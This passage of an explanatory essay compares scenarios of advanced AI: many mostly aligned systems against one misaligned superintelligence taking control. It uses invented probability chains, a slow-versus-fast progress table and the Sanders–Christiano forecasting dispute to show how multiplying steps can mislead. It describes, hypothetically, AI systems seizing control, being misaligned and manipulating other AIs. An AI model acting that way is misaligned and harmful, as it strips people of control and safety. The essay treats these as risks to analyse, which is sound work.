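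All four of these reasons are about alignment, speed or control. The number of systems matters more when comparing the views of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun thinks AI breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He likens it to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

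Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about dangers that allow no recovery. So having many systems reassures LeCun only because he also thinks the good ones could repair the damage, and someone could accept everything he says about breakthroughs spreading and still side with Yampolskiy.

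The counts describe the guests of one podcast, many of whom don't work on AI safety, so we shouldn't read them as a poll.

### Turning the reasons into probabilities

Someone might compare the two futures by breaking each into steps, guessing the chance of each step and multiplying those chances together. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the good future needs several powerful systems to persist (50%), most of them to be aligned (70%), society to have prepared (70%), and its defences to hold against the systems that go wrong (60%). Its chance is

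0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 15%

Suppose the bad future needs one system to take control (50%), that system to be misaligned (50%), and people then to die or lose control for good (80%). Its chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%

A single misaligned superintelligence looks more likely than many mostly aligned AGIs, but the two futures together have only about a 35% chance. The remaining 65% covers all other outcomes, such as a single aligned system or many systems that ally against people.

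Small changes in these guesses could also change the order. If the chance that several systems persist rises from 50% to 60%, the chance that one takes control falls to 40%, which makes the good future about 18% likely and the bad one 16%. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by at least thirty percentage points on how likely an intelligence explosion is, so a ten-point error in any of these guesses would hardly be surprising.

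### Steps that depend on one another

The multiplication above assumes the steps are independent, but several of them depend on how quickly AI improves. Slow progress gives rivals time to catch up, researchers time to work on alignment, and governments time to prepare. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely, and the chances differ between the two cases as follows.

| Step | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
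|---|---|---|---|
| Several systems persist | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Most are aligned | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Society has prepared | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Defences hold | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| **Good future** | **58%** | **1.5%** | **30%** |
| One system takes control | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| It is misaligned | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| People die or lose control for good | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| **Bad future** | **4%** | **50%** | **27%** |

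The average for each step is still the guess we started with. But the good future is now twice as likely as before, at 30%, and slightly more likely than the bad one. Both have become more likely because the steps in each tend to succeed or fail together.

We can fix this by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. In this example, if several systems have persisted, progress was probably slow, so the chance that most of them are aligned rises from 70% to 82%. This is hard to do, because by the fourth step we have to imagine a world in which three uncertain things have all gone well.

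### Why long chains of steps can mislead

Almost anything looks unlikely when it is broken into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to about 11%, while ten with a 90% chance each multiply to about 35%. Few people could say whether 80% or 90% better describes their opinion about any one step, yet using 90% for every step more than triples the result.

Ted Sanders and a co-author ran into this problem when they estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They multiplied about ten factors, and Christiano objected in 2023 that he couldn't tell what some of them were probabilities of. One was a 70% figure connected with war. He argued that a war wouldn't make AGI impossible, so the 70% was an adjustment for delay, not the probability of a separate condition that had to be met.

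Christiano also suspected that the forecast used the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence for more than one obstacle. Part of this objection rested on his inference that, by the forecast's reasoning, the cars had far too little computing power. Sanders replied that the forecast made no such claim, and Christiano accepted that the inference probably wasn't justified. Still, if one piece of evidence lowers several factors, multiplying them counts that evidence several times. Sanders also argued that forecasting the factors separately was easier than combining them implicitly, and that the later estimates already assumed success in the earlier steps. That assumption does answer the worry about dependence, provided the forecasters really imagined those earlier successes.

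A chain also describes only one route to an outcome. In the invented example, people might do well among many AI systems even if society hadn't prepared, because an early, harmless failure frightened governments into acting. People might also lose control to many systems without any single one taking over. The 15% and the 20% leave out both possibilities, so they aren't the overall probabilities of people doing well or badly.
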